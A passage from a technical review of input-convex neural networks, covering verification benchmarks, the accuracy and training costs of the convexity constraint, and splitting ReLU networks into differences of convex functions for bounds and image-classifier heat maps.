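One limitation is that the timings come from problems that seem to suit convex networks. Before choosing a convex network, Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira recommend training a small ordinary network and two small convex ones, one on the target and one on its negative, to see whether either convex network is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one. Similar trials suggested that palatability, well flow, pipe pressure and wine quality were all nearly convex or concave. The timings therefore don't apply to targets like g, which a convex network might fit so poorly that its quick answer would be wrong.

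The other is that the tests used the standard encoding and mostly default solver settings for the ordinary networks. The triangle for each unit shrinks if the solver first finds a narrower range from L to U, and stronger encodings exist. These improvements could shorten some of the hour-long searches, but the largest networks tested had only 300 hidden units, and the number of possible combinations still grows exponentially with the number of units.

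### What general-purpose verifiers can now do

Specialised verification programs handle much larger ordinary networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. In the main track, each program had to prove a property or find a counterexample for 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108.

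The table shows the winner's results on three groups of ordinary ReLU networks.

| Task | Inputs | Weights and constants | Time per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Image classification, fully connected networks | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Image classification with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

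Researchers' first attempts on the aircraft network problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three programs now solve them all within the time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The competition winner runs bound propagation on a graphics processor, branches if the bounds are too loose, and also uses the binary encoding for smaller networks. Convex networks also benefit from these tools, because they are ReLU networks with extra sign restrictions. But the published benchmark descriptions mention no input-convex networks, so the competition doesn't measure that benefit.

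The number of weights is a poor predictor of difficulty. Most of the image problems test whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its class. Within such a small range of inputs, many units are always on or always off and need no branching. The food problem covers all possible baskets, so many more units can switch, and the solver must also plan costs and transport. This may be why Gurobi could not solve it with a network of 150 hidden units, while verifiers can handle image networks with millions of weights.

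Some problems remain hard even when the changes to an image are small. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. In an initial run on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5 per cent, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. The competition used 60 of these problems, with extra weight on difficult ones, and the winner solved 38.

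Correctness matters as well as speed, because verifiers contain bugs. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner, but 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope eventually to require a proof whenever a verifier claims that no counterexample exists. The dual multipliers already provide such a proof for lower bounds on a convex network's output.

### Bounds that cannot be exact

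Interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation, give each unit a lowest and a highest possible value. They are fast, and the most successful methods for training networks to be verifiable rely on them. But they can be inaccurate even for very simple convex functions.

For example, |x| can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the box from −1 to 1. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so interval bounds put the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. Writing the same function as x + ReLU(−2x) gives bounds of −1 and 3, so the lower bound is loose too, since the true minimum is 0.

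*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Mirman and colleagues that no ReLU network computing |x| has exact interval bounds on every input box. The bounds can be arbitrarily close to exact, but the known constructions need ever larger networks as the permitted error shrinks.

The triangle relaxation does better. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex piecewise affine function of one input has a ReLU network for which the triangle bounds are exact. They also prove that this fails with two inputs, since no finite ReLU network for max{x₁, x₂} gives exact triangle bounds on every box. For example, if the function is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the relaxation gives the correct minimum of 0 on the unit square but a maximum of 1.5 instead of 1.

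The exact range of this function is nevertheless easy to find. One LP gives the minimum, and four forward passes give the corner values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the maximum is 1. A verifier that ignores a network's convexity and bounds its units one at a time can therefore miss an answer that is easy to compute using convexity.

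## What does the convexity constraint cost?

A convex network can be less accurate than an ordinary one for three reasons. The target function may not be convex, the network may need many more layers or units to match a convex target, or training may fail to find good weights. The reason matters because making a convex network larger won't let it fit a nonconvex target, but better starting weights can fix a failed training run.

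### Targets that are not convex

Take the product x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. It equals −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 0 at the centre, halfway between them. Any convex function F satisfies

F(0, 0) ≤ ½F(1, −1) + ½F(−1, 1).

If F is always within e of the product, the left side is at least −e and the right side is at most −1 + e, so e is at least 0.5. The ICNN F(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − 0.5 achieves this minimum error. A network that always outputs 0 has a largest error of 1, so the best convex function only halves that error.

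The average error also has a minimum above zero. Along any line where s = x₁ + x₂ is constant, the product is highest in the middle and falls towards both ends. The convex function with the least squared error on such a line is constant and equal to the product's average there. Taking this average on every line gives the function (s² + 2|s| − 2)/6. If all points of the square are equally likely, this function explains 11/15, or 73 per cent, of the variance in the product. No ICNN can do better, whatever its size or amount of training data, while an ordinary ReLU network with enough units can approximate the product as closely as the user likes.

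Training on −x₁x₂ instead of x₁x₂ doesn't help, because it is the same surface reflected and isn't convex either. But if x₁ is the only decision input, a partially convex network can fit the product, because it is a straight line in x₁ for every fixed x₂.

Another option is to subtract a fixed curve. Adding ½x₁² + ½x₂² to the product gives ½(x₁ + x₂)², which is convex. A function h is semiconvex if h(x) + (ρ/2)‖x‖² is convex for some ρ ≥ 0, and Park and Kim fit such functions with an ICNN minus that quadratic. This removes the bias but weakens the guarantees. A slope s of h now gives only

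h(x′) ≥ h(x) + sᵀ(x′ − x) − (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖²,

and a local minimum need not be global. The user must also know a suitable ρ in advance.

A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting. Chen and colleagues trained a convex and an ordinary recurrent network to predict the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office. The error was 0.054 for the convex network, 0.051 for the ordinary one and 0.240 for a standard linear model. They then used each model to choose temperature settings for the next six hours, and report energy savings of 23.3 per cent with the convex network, 11.7 per cent with the ordinary one and 4.1 per cent with the linear model. The gradient-based search on the ordinary network could stop at a poor local minimum, so starting it from several points might have narrowed the gap.

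### Convex targets that need many layers

A large enough ICNN can closely approximate a convex target function. Chen and colleagues prove that for any convex function with bounded slopes on a closed and bounded set, and any ε > 0, some ICNN stays within ε of the function everywhere on that set.

The proof first approximates the function by a maximum of finitely many affine functions, which can be tangents to the function. Suppose the function's slope is at most K in every direction and every input is within r of a point with a tangent. Moving from that point to the input raises the function by at most Kr and lowers the tangent by at most Kr, so the gap between them is at most 2Kr. Choosing r = ε/(2K) makes the gap at most ε. An ICNN can then compute the maximum of the tangents exactly.

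For smooth functions the gap shrinks faster. If the slope changes at a rate of at most M and every point is within r of a tangent point, the gap is at most Mr²/2. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, M is 2, and tangents at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 leave a gap of at most 0.0625. The running maximum turns these five tangents into a network with four layers of one unit each. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to improve expressivity of convex ReLU neural networks?* that a network with about one layer per affine piece is far from practical.

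The number of tangents also grows quickly with the number of inputs d. Park and Kim show that maxima of affine functions can reach an error of ε in values and slopes with on the order of ε^(−d) parameters. They prove the same rate for semiconvex functions and for smooth increasing functions of a convex function. For quasiconvex functions, whose sets {h ≤ c} are convex for every c, their bound rises to ε^(−(d+1)) and covers only the error in values. These bounds come from particular constructions, and an ICNN can sometimes be far smaller, like the one that approximated the sum of squares with a few hundred units.

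The need for extra depth is a more definite handicap. Bakaev and colleagues prove that an ICNN needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, however wide the layers are, while an ordinary ReLU network needs only two.

An ordinary network can compute the maximum of four numbers by comparing them in pairs, as max{max{x₁, x₂}, max{x₃, x₄}}. With a = max{x₁, x₂} and b = max{x₃, x₄}, the outer maximum is ReLU(a − b) + b. An ICNN can't use this formula because b already contains a ReLU, so the term −b needs a negative weight, which the sign rule forbids.

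Bakaev and colleagues prove the general case geometrically. They leave out the constants, so that each function is a maximum of linear functions, and treat the slopes of those linear functions as the corners of a polytope. For the maximum of three numbers, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which form a triangle. In an ICNN, adding functions adds their polytopes point by point, applying ReLU adds at most one new corner, and a direct connection from the input only shifts the polytope. If several polytopes add up to a triangle, each is a scaled copy of that triangle or a single point. So addition can't build a triangle from simpler shapes, and every new corner needs another ReLU layer. The same is true of the n-cornered polytope for the maximum of n numbers, so getting from one corner to n takes n − 1 layers.

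For any number of layers k, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of three inputs that an ordinary ReLU network can compute with two layers but an ICNN cannot compute with k.

Their bounds concern exact computation, but a shallow ICNN can also fail to approximate. An ICNN with one hidden layer is a sum of convex functions, each of which depends on a single weighted combination of the inputs. Popoviciu's inequality, a classical result about convex functions of one variable, therefore applies to the whole network. For any inputs u, v and w,

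F(u) + F(v) + F(w) + 3F((u + v + w)/3) ≥ 2F((u + v)/2) + 2F((v + w)/2) + 2F((w + u)/2).

The convex function max{0, x₁, x₂} violates this inequality at u = (1, 1), v = (0, −1) and w = (−1, 0), where the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Replacing the function with a network that is within e of it changes each side by at most 6e, so the network can satisfy the inequality only if e is at least 1/12, or about 0.08. Adding width cannot reduce the error below this bound, but adding a second layer can reduce it to zero.

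Some convex functions need exponentially large ICNNs at any depth. Hertrich and Loho prove this using the fact that a small ICNN always yields a small LP, so a function without a small LP has no small ICNN. One example involves matchings. A matching is a set of lines in a graph that share no points, and the largest total weight of a matching is a convex function of the lines' weights. Fast algorithms compute this function, but every LP that describes it is exponentially large. Functions that engineers fit to data may be much simpler than these worst cases.

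### Why nonnegative weights are hard to train

A network that can represent a target may still fail to learn it. In an earlier experiment, ReLU ICNNs fitted ½‖x‖² badly even though they were larger than a network that represents it almost exactly. In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer attribute the slow training of ICNNs to their initial weights.

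Training usually starts from random weights centred on zero, so that positive and negative contributions roughly cancel, which can't happen when all the weights are nonnegative. If each layer has 100 units and the starting weights have the usual standard deviation for ReLU networks, about 0.14, setting the negative weights to zero leaves an average weight of about 0.056. If the average output in one layer is 0.4, the ReLU inputs in the next layer average 100 × 0.056 × 0.4, or about 2.2, and those in the following layer about 13. Nearly every ReLU is then active, so the network starts out almost affine. The units in each layer also rise and fall together, which makes it hard for them to learn different things.

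Hoedt and Klambauer start each unit with a negative constant that cancels the average of its weighted sum. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive numbers, and choose its mean and spread so that the weighted sums keep the same variance and correlation from layer to layer. They aim for a correlation of ½, because uncorrelated units would require an average weight of zero and perfectly correlated units would all do the same thing. With 100 units per layer, their formulas give an average weight of about 0.018, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a constant of about −0.7. Half the weights start below 0.004, so each unit initially depends mainly on a few units in the previous layer.

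In image classification tests using networks with five hidden layers, input-convex neural networks (ICNNs) with default starting weights could not reduce the training loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to the level of an ordinary network. ICNNs with the new starting weights learned much as the ordinary network did.

Hoedt and Klambauer's second test was to predict twelve toxic effects of molecules. They measured the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one. The ICNN's overall AUC was 80.6 per cent with the new weights and 78.3 per cent with the default ones. The improved ICNN beat an ordinary network on some effects (77.9 against 74.3 per cent on one) and did worse than it on others (81.4 against 86.2 per cent on one). The method has yet to work well for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.

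### Accuracy in image classification

In *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues trained convolutional networks under the sign rule. They also widened the first layer, whose weights can be negative, transformed the inputs to be uncorrelated and centred on zero, and replaced ReLU with ELU, which equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 for negative t. ELU is convex and increasing, and its negative outputs let a hidden layer pass negative values to the next layer.

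Their networks compute one convex score per class and choose the class with the highest. The region assigned to a class need not be convex, so this design is more flexible than a single convex score, but it loses the simple certified radius. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Design | Images | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Convex, training | Convex, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 63.8 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
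| All-convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 90.6 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 91.1 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-100 | 84.6 | 32.7 | 46.9 | 41.1 |
| All-convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 97.9 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 65.1 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 98.4 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 68.5 |

Among convolutional networks, the convex versions were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on ten classes and 4 to 7 points less accurate on a hundred. Among fully connected networks, which overfit badly on images, the convex versions were 6 to 8 points more accurate. Using an ordinary network to weight the outputs of three convex ones raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 92.8 and 93.3 per cent for the two convolutional designs, but the combination is no longer convex.

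Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that convexity prevents networks from memorising their training data. When they replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, an ordinary fully connected network learned every label, while the convex version stayed at chance. With 40 per cent of the labels randomised, the ordinary all-convolutional network had a test accuracy of 61.8 per cent at the end of training, compared with 81.0 per cent for the convex one.

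Most of that advantage disappears if training stops at the right moment. At its best point, the ordinary network reached 80.5 per cent and the convex one reached 81.6. The convex network may also resist memorising partly because of the training difficulties described above, since a network that learns slowly also memorises slowly. Hoedt and Klambauer trained convex classifiers in a similar way and did not find the same improvement on test data.

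### Transport maps and image reconstruction

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution of points onto another with the least total squared distance. Under mild conditions the best map is the gradient of a convex function, so an ICNN seems like the natural tool. Biologists have used ICNNs to predict how cells respond to treatment.

Optimal transport is difficult for input-convex neural networks (ICNNs) because the transport map is the network's gradient, not its value. A pure ReLU network has a constant gradient on each linear piece, so it would send every point in a piece to the same destination. Smooth activations avoid this, but gradients remain harder to approximate than values. Gagneux and colleagues write that ICNNs show poor expressivity when scaled up, citing 2023 work on transport by Korotin and colleagues, who train ordinary networks to produce the map directly.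 This gives up the guarantee that the map is the gradient of a convex function.

Image reconstruction has a different conflict. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) describes the task as recovering an object from indirect measurements, such as a patient's tissue density from X-rays. Many images may fit the measurements, so the software minimises a misfit plus a regulariser, a function that gives plausible images low values. If the measurements depend linearly on the image, the squared misfit is convex. Adding a convex regulariser keeps the whole problem convex, so every local minimum is global.

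Averaging two sharp images usually produces a blurred one that looks wrong, but a convex regulariser can't penalise the blurred image more than it penalises the two originals on average. If a pixel should be either black or white, a convex regulariser can't give grey a higher penalty than both black and white. A nonconvex regulariser can, but it may introduce false minima.

Melnyk and Neumayer note that learned methods improve results in practice but often sacrifice explainability or convergence guarantees. Doctors need to know whether an abnormality in a scan is real or a product of the software. Convexity ensures that the abnormality didn't appear just because the optimiser stopped in the wrong place, but the learned regulariser can still be wrong.

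### When the right shape improves accuracy

If the target function is convex, the constraint gives the network information that the training data may lack. Park and Kim tested this on the Monge–Ampère equation, which prescribes the determinant of a function's Hessian at every point. They chose a problem with a convex solution and trained networks of about 14,000 parameters using only the equation and the solution's values on the boundary. The table shows the combined error in values and slopes, averaged over three runs.

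| Inputs | Convex network | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with a convexity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 2.05 | 1.97 |

A convex network suits this problem particularly well. With two inputs, reversing a function's sign leaves the determinant unchanged, so the equation alone allows both convex and concave solutions.

When Park and Kim instead trained on the values of a known semiconvex function, the ordinary networks were more accurate than the network with the correct shape built in. Their error was 0.013 against 0.031 with two inputs, and 0.45 against 0.51 with eight. A correct constraint seems to help most when the data don't already determine the function's shape.

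Data often don't determine a function's shape outside the range they cover. In another experiment, Park and Kim's target was the logarithm of a convex function, and their network applied a learned increasing function to an ICNN. They trained it with every input between −1 and 1, then tested it on the range from −2 to 2. With 32 inputs, its error was 0.19, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network and 0.38 for one with a penalty based on the true shape. But with 16 inputs, the penalised network had the lower error, 0.27 compared with 0.34 for Park and Kim's network.

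Beyond the data, the output of a purely convex network can't fall below any tangent taken within the data. This tangent bound rules out sudden dips. But it also forces a network that is rising at the edge of its data to keep rising at least as steeply, which is a defect if the target levels off there.

Huang, Grinspun and Chang (2025) use convexity in *Odd-DC* to keep simulations of soft objects stable under forces larger than those in training. In a small demonstration, they fitted an ordinary network and an ICNN to x² + y² inside a disc of radius 2. Outside the disc, the ordinary network oscillated, while the ICNN continued smoothly.

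Convexity alone doesn't suit their main task. Pushing an object the opposite way should produce roughly the opposite displacement, so the function should satisfy f(−q) = −f(q). If f is convex, then f(−q) is convex and −f(q) is concave. The two can be equal only if f is linear. Huang and colleagues therefore use

f(q) = c(q) − c(−q),

where c is an ICNN. They report better results than with unrestricted networks in more than fifty scenarios.

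Huang and colleagues' design can represent functions that oscillate as much as any ordinary ReLU network with the same symmetry, so their additional claim that it suppresses oscillation everywhere is too strong. Any piecewise affine function can be written as a(q) − b(q), with a and b convex. If the function also satisfies the symmetry condition, choosing c(q) = ½a(q) + ½b(−q) puts it in their form. The improvement they measured must therefore come from the functions that training tends to produce.

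### Testing whether convexity fits the data

A practitioner can calculate the best fit that any convex function could achieve on a data set. Given inputs x_i and measured outputs y_i, choose fitted values ŷ_i and slopes s_i that minimise Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)², subject to

ŷ_j ≥ ŷ_i + s_iᵀ(x_j − x_i) for every pair i and j.

Finding the convex function with the lowest squared error on a data set is a convex problem, and no convex network can have a lower squared error on the same data. If this error is well above the measurement noise, the target isn't convex. The problem has about a million inequality constraints for 1,000 examples, so it may be necessary to use a sample of a large data set.

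A low error from a convex fit is weaker evidence about whether the target is convex than a high error is. At the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square, the convex function |x₁ + x₂| − 1 matches the product x₁x₂ exactly, so the error is zero even though the product is not convex. Adding the centre of the square raises the lowest possible total squared error to 2/3. The data can show a violation of convexity only if some example lies between others, and with dozens of input variables there may be no such example.

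If the target is a simulator, or if an ordinary network already fits it well, the user can choose which points to test for convexity. The test fails if the value at a midpoint exceeds the average of the values at the two ends. Random checks can miss large violations. Park and Kim tested ordinary networks for quasiconvexity, a weaker property, at 12,000 random sets of points. With 16 inputs, only 0.014 per cent of the checks failed. When they started from 128 such sets and adjusted the points to make the violation as large as possible, they found one about as large as the network's typical range of outputs. The same kind of search works for convexity. In a partially convex design, it should vary only the decision inputs and keep the context fixed.

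Training small convex and ordinary networks side by side, as in the food and wine problems, shows how much worse the convex network fits overall, but not why. A control experiment can help separate the causes by training the same convex network, at the same inputs, on outputs from a known convex function, such as a maximum of random affine functions. If the network fits these outputs poorly, its starting weights or size need attention. If it fits them well but still fits the real data much worse than an ordinary network does, the target's shape is the likelier problem.

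Anyone who plans to extrapolate should also hold out the most extreme examples and test on them separately, because a target that looks convex in the middle of its range may level off at the ends.

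## Can an ordinary ReLU network be read in the same way?

An ordinary ReLU network may compute a convex function even if some of its weights are negative where an ICNN requires nonnegative ones. The tangent plane at any input is then a lower bound on the whole function, just as in an ICNN. If the function isn't convex, a user can still rewrite the network as one convex network minus another and apply these bounds to each of the two.

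### When an ordinary network is convex

Gagneux and colleagues worked out which weights make a ReLU network convex. Their condition applies at inputs where exactly one hidden unit switches on or off. Let D be the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's value at such an input. Backpropagation finds D by multiplying the weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products, excluding paths through units that are off. When the unit turns on, the output's slope in the direction of crossing changes by D times a positive number. A negative D would bend the graph downwards, so a convex network needs D ≥ 0 at every such input.

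The condition is also sufficient if every unit switches alone somewhere and every kink comes from a single unit. Gagneux and colleagues expect a slightly modified version to hold for almost all choices of weights. An ICNN keeps D nonnegative at every input, but convexity requires this only where the unit switches, so a convex network can have some negative weights.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can hardly be convex without being an ICNN, because D is the unit's output weight. The earlier example ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) is convex only because both units switch at x = 0, and merging them gives the ICNN ½x + ½ReLU(x). Gagneux and colleagues prove that any convex function computed by a ReLU network with one hidden layer can also be computed by an ICNN with one hidden layer of the same width.

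Two hidden layers are enough to break this equivalence. Their example is

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(b − a − 1) + ReLU(2a + b − 0.5),

where a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂). The weight of −1 on a violates the sign rule. When a switches, its value is 0, so the first outer unit is on only if b is greater than 1. The other outer unit is then on too, and D is −1 + 2 = 1. If the first outer unit is off, D is 2 or 0. The derivative for b is never negative either, so F is convex.

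No ICNN with two layers of two units can compute F, but one with five layers of one unit each can. F is the maximum of six affine functions, so the deeper network can compute it with the running maximum that Chen and colleagues use in their approximation proof.

### Testing a trained network

For one hidden layer, the test only requires merging any units that switch at the same inputs and checking the signs of the remaining output weights. The function g fails because one of these weights is −1.5.

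A deeper network needs a separate check for every combination of on and off states in which a unit can switch. To compute D for each combination, Gagneux and colleagues fix those states, set the constants after the unit to zero and feed the number 1 forward from the unit. This avoids listing the paths, whose number grows exponentially with depth, but the user still has to find all the combinations, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

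They build on an algorithm that Berzins published in 2023, which locates the boundaries between pieces within a bounded region. It takes a few seconds for networks with up to ten layers of hundreds of units and millions of pieces. Their experiments used much smaller networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to seven units. For each size, they drew 10,000 random sets of weights. With two units per layer, a random network has a 1/64 chance of obeying the sign rule, and convex networks were about four times as common as networks that obey it. Adding a single unit more than doubled this ratio. These figures describe random weights, so they don't show how often training produces a convex function.

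There is probably no convexity test that is fast for every deep network. Bolte and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network N that is never negative and equals 0 at the origin. If no assignment makes the formula true, N is 0 everywhere, so −N is convex. Otherwise N is positive at some input x. The average of −N at x and −x is then below 0, but −N is 0 at their midpoint, the origin, so −N is not convex. A fast convexity test would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any given formula can be true.

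### Splitting a network into two convex halves

Every ReLU network is the difference of two convex networks, and Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, describe a way to find them layer by layer. The procedure stores the hidden values of each layer as a difference, a⁺ − a⁻. It also writes the next weight matrix as W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ holds the sizes of the negative ones. With constants b, the next layer computes

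z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻ + b,

z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻.

The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is the argument that the original network would compute. To apply ReLU, the procedure uses the identity

ReLU(z⁺ − z⁻) = max{z⁺, z⁻} − z⁻,

so the new a⁺ is max{z⁺, z⁻} and the new a⁻ is z⁻. Both are convex, because the procedure only adds convex functions with nonnegative weights and takes maxima. At the output layer, z⁺ and z⁻ are the two halves.

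The first layer's weights can have any sign without breaking convexity, so a user can start with a⁺ equal to the first hidden values and a⁻ equal to 0. Zimmermann and Loho split the first layer too, which makes both halves increase with every input.

For the tent ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), the second layer has z⁺ = 1 and z⁻ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The tent is therefore max{1, |x|} − |x|.

For g, which has one hidden layer, the procedure only separates the positive output weights from the negative one. This gives the same two functions as in the margin example:

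p(x) = |x| + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) and q(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x − 1), with g = p − q.

| Inputs | Slope of p | Slope of q | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 < x < 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 < x < 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x > 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The slopes of p and q never decrease from left to right. The drop in the slope of g at x = 1 comes from subtracting q.

Zimmermann and Loho also propose a split for networks that multiply hidden values, as transformers do, but their proof wrongly treats products of positive numbers as convex. For example, x₁x₂ equals 3 at both (1, 3) and (3, 1) but 4 at their midpoint. The identity uv = ½(u + v)² − ½(u² + v²) can repair this step, because the square of a nonnegative convex function is convex.

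### Bounds from the two halves

A lower bound on g needs a lower bound on p and an upper bound on q. The tangent to p at x = 1.5 gives p(x) ≥ x everywhere. On the range from 0 to 3, q lies on or below the line joining (0, 0) and (3, 3), so q(x) ≤ x there. Subtracting gives g(x) ≥ 0 on that range, and no higher bound is possible because g(0) = 0.

On most ranges, the bound is loose. From −2 to 3, the line above q is 0.6(x + 2), and the lowest value of p(x) − 0.6(x + 2) is −1.2, the same bound that the solver's relaxation gave for g. Splitting the range at x = 1 makes the bounds exact, because q is affine on each side.

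So the split turns verification into an easy problem, the lower bound on p, and a hard one, the upper bound on q.

A bound that takes less computation uses the steepest slope of q, as in the certificate for the margin between two convex scores. At x = 1.5, g is 0.75, the slope of p is 1 and the steepest slope of q is 1.5. The certificate guarantees that g stays positive within 0.75/(1 + 1.5) = 0.3 of that input, although the nearest zero is actually 1.5 away.

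### Too many possible splits

Adding the same convex function to both halves leaves their difference unchanged. For example, g can also be written as [p(x) + 10|x|] − [q(x) + 10|x|]. At x = 1.5, this changes the slopes of the halves from 1 and 1.5 to 11 and 11.5, but the slope of g is still −0.5. The certified distance shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.03. The user therefore learns little about the network from the slope of either half alone.

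For a function of one input, the natural choice is to put the upward bends in p and the downward bends in q, as the split above does. Finding the split with the fewest pieces is harder with several inputs. *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024) studies this problem by first fixing where p and q may have kinks. The possible splits then form a polyhedron, and if it has only one corner, only one split has the fewest pieces.

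The halves can be much more complicated than the original function. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives a split in which each half has at most k^(2d+1) pieces, where k is the number of pieces in the original and d is the number of inputs. With 100 pieces and ten inputs, that limit is 10⁴². This limit comes from one construction, so other splits may have far fewer pieces.

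The layer-by-layer procedure avoids listing pieces, but the values in its two halves can become enormous. In an ordinary network, hidden values stay moderate because positive and negative contributions cancel. The halves have no negative weights after the first layer, so their values keep growing and cancel only in the final subtraction. When Zimmermann and Loho split VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the hidden values reached about 10¹⁸ in the late layers. Rounding errors reached about 10⁹, even though the software tried to correct them at each layer.

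Shifting a⁺ and a⁻ by the same amount doesn't change their difference, so in principle shifting can keep the values small. The main experiments instead multiply the values by 0.1 whenever one exceeds 10, then correct them so that their difference matches the original network's values.

### Explaining image classifiers with a split

Zimmermann and Loho use the split to produce heat maps, which assign each part of an image a score for its influence on the classifier's decision. Their methods adapt three existing ones:

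- SplitGrad averages the slopes of a half with respect to its hidden values.
- SplitCAM multiplies those slopes by the hidden values before adding them up.
- SplitLRP starts with the output and passes shares of it backwards, in proportion to each unit's contribution.

SplitGrad and SplitCAM don't use the true slopes of the convex half, because these are also very large. At each layer, the software subtracts α times the product of the absolute weights in later layers from the slopes. With α = 0, the slopes are unchanged. With α = 0.5, the contributions from units that are off cancel, leaving a multiple of the ordinary gradient. Values in between keep some information from units that are off, which the ordinary gradient leaves out.

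They tested the methods on VGG16 and on ResNet18, another image classifier, using photographs in which people had outlined the main object. They chose layers and settings on 50 images and tested on 566 others. The table compares the best split method with the best existing method in their main VGG16 results. The best method and layer depended on the measure.

| Measure | Better if | Best split method | Best existing method | Random map |
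|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images whose top-scoring pixel is on the object | Higher | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.458 |
| Share of the map's total score on the object | Higher | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.425 |
| Pixel flipping: fall in the class score as the top 20% of pixels disappear | Higher | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.59 |
| Selectivity: a similar test that alters the image more smoothly | Lower | 2.73 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
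| Change in the map after small changes to the image | Lower | 0.28 | 0.38 | – |

The largest relative gain was in stability, but an existing method did slightly better at pixel flipping. On ResNet18 the split methods' advantage nearly disappeared. The top-scoring pixel was on the object in 97.2 per cent of images with the best split method and 97.1 per cent with LayerCAM, the existing method that SplitCAM adapts. In the pixel-flipping test, the best split method scored 1.40 and the best existing one 1.76. Zimmermann and Loho say their methods improve on the state of the art for both networks in every category, but on ResNet18 an existing method also gave the most stable maps.

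A map can also find the object without showing what the classifier used. A map of just the object's outline, included as a check, scored perfectly on the first two measures, but its pixel-flipping score of 1.05 was worse than that of a random map. A map can therefore do well on the first two measures by matching a person's idea of what matters, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

The next table gives SplitGrad's results for different values of α at a late layer of VGG16, using a version of the split that keeps both halves convex. Comparing these results helps show whether convexity explains the gains.

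| α | Top pixel on object | Share of score on object | Pixel flipping | Change in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary gradient) | 0.898 | 0.543 | 1.53 | 0.617 |
| 0.4 | 0.947 | 0.604 | 1.59 | 0.443 |
| 0.3 | 0.283 | 0.425 | 0.24 | 0.062 |
| 0 (slopes of the convex half) | 0.641 | 0.456 | 0.58 | 0.008 |

The slopes of the convex half did worse than the ordinary gradient on every measure except stability. The best maps came from α = 0.4, which gives neither the network's slopes nor the supporting slopes of a convex half. These maps may highlight useful parts of an image, but they don't provide a bound on the output. Several of the best results also use a simpler rule for pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, and that rule does not preserve the convexity of the halves.

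The high stability at α = 0 may not be a strength either. Zimmermann and Loho note that maps from the two halves look very similar because they differ only by the gradient of the original network. A map from one half can therefore show mostly what the two halves share, and this shared part cancels in the network's output.

A further test supports this concern. Replacing the weights in the last three layers of VGG16 with random numbers should change any map that reflects the classifier's decision, but it barely changed the order in which SplitLRP ranked the pixels. The correlation between the old and new maps was at least 0.999, which the paper attributes to the growth of values in the halves. SplitCAM's maps changed more, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.73 at α = 0.4, compared with about 0.12 for LayerCAM.

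### Minimising a difference

A split also lets us search for low outputs with the convex–concave procedure. Each step replaces q with its tangent at the current input, then moves to the minimum of the resulting convex function, p minus the tangent. This cannot raise g, because q never falls below its tangent, so p minus the tangent never falls below g, and the two are equal at the current input. For ReLU networks, each step is a linear program.

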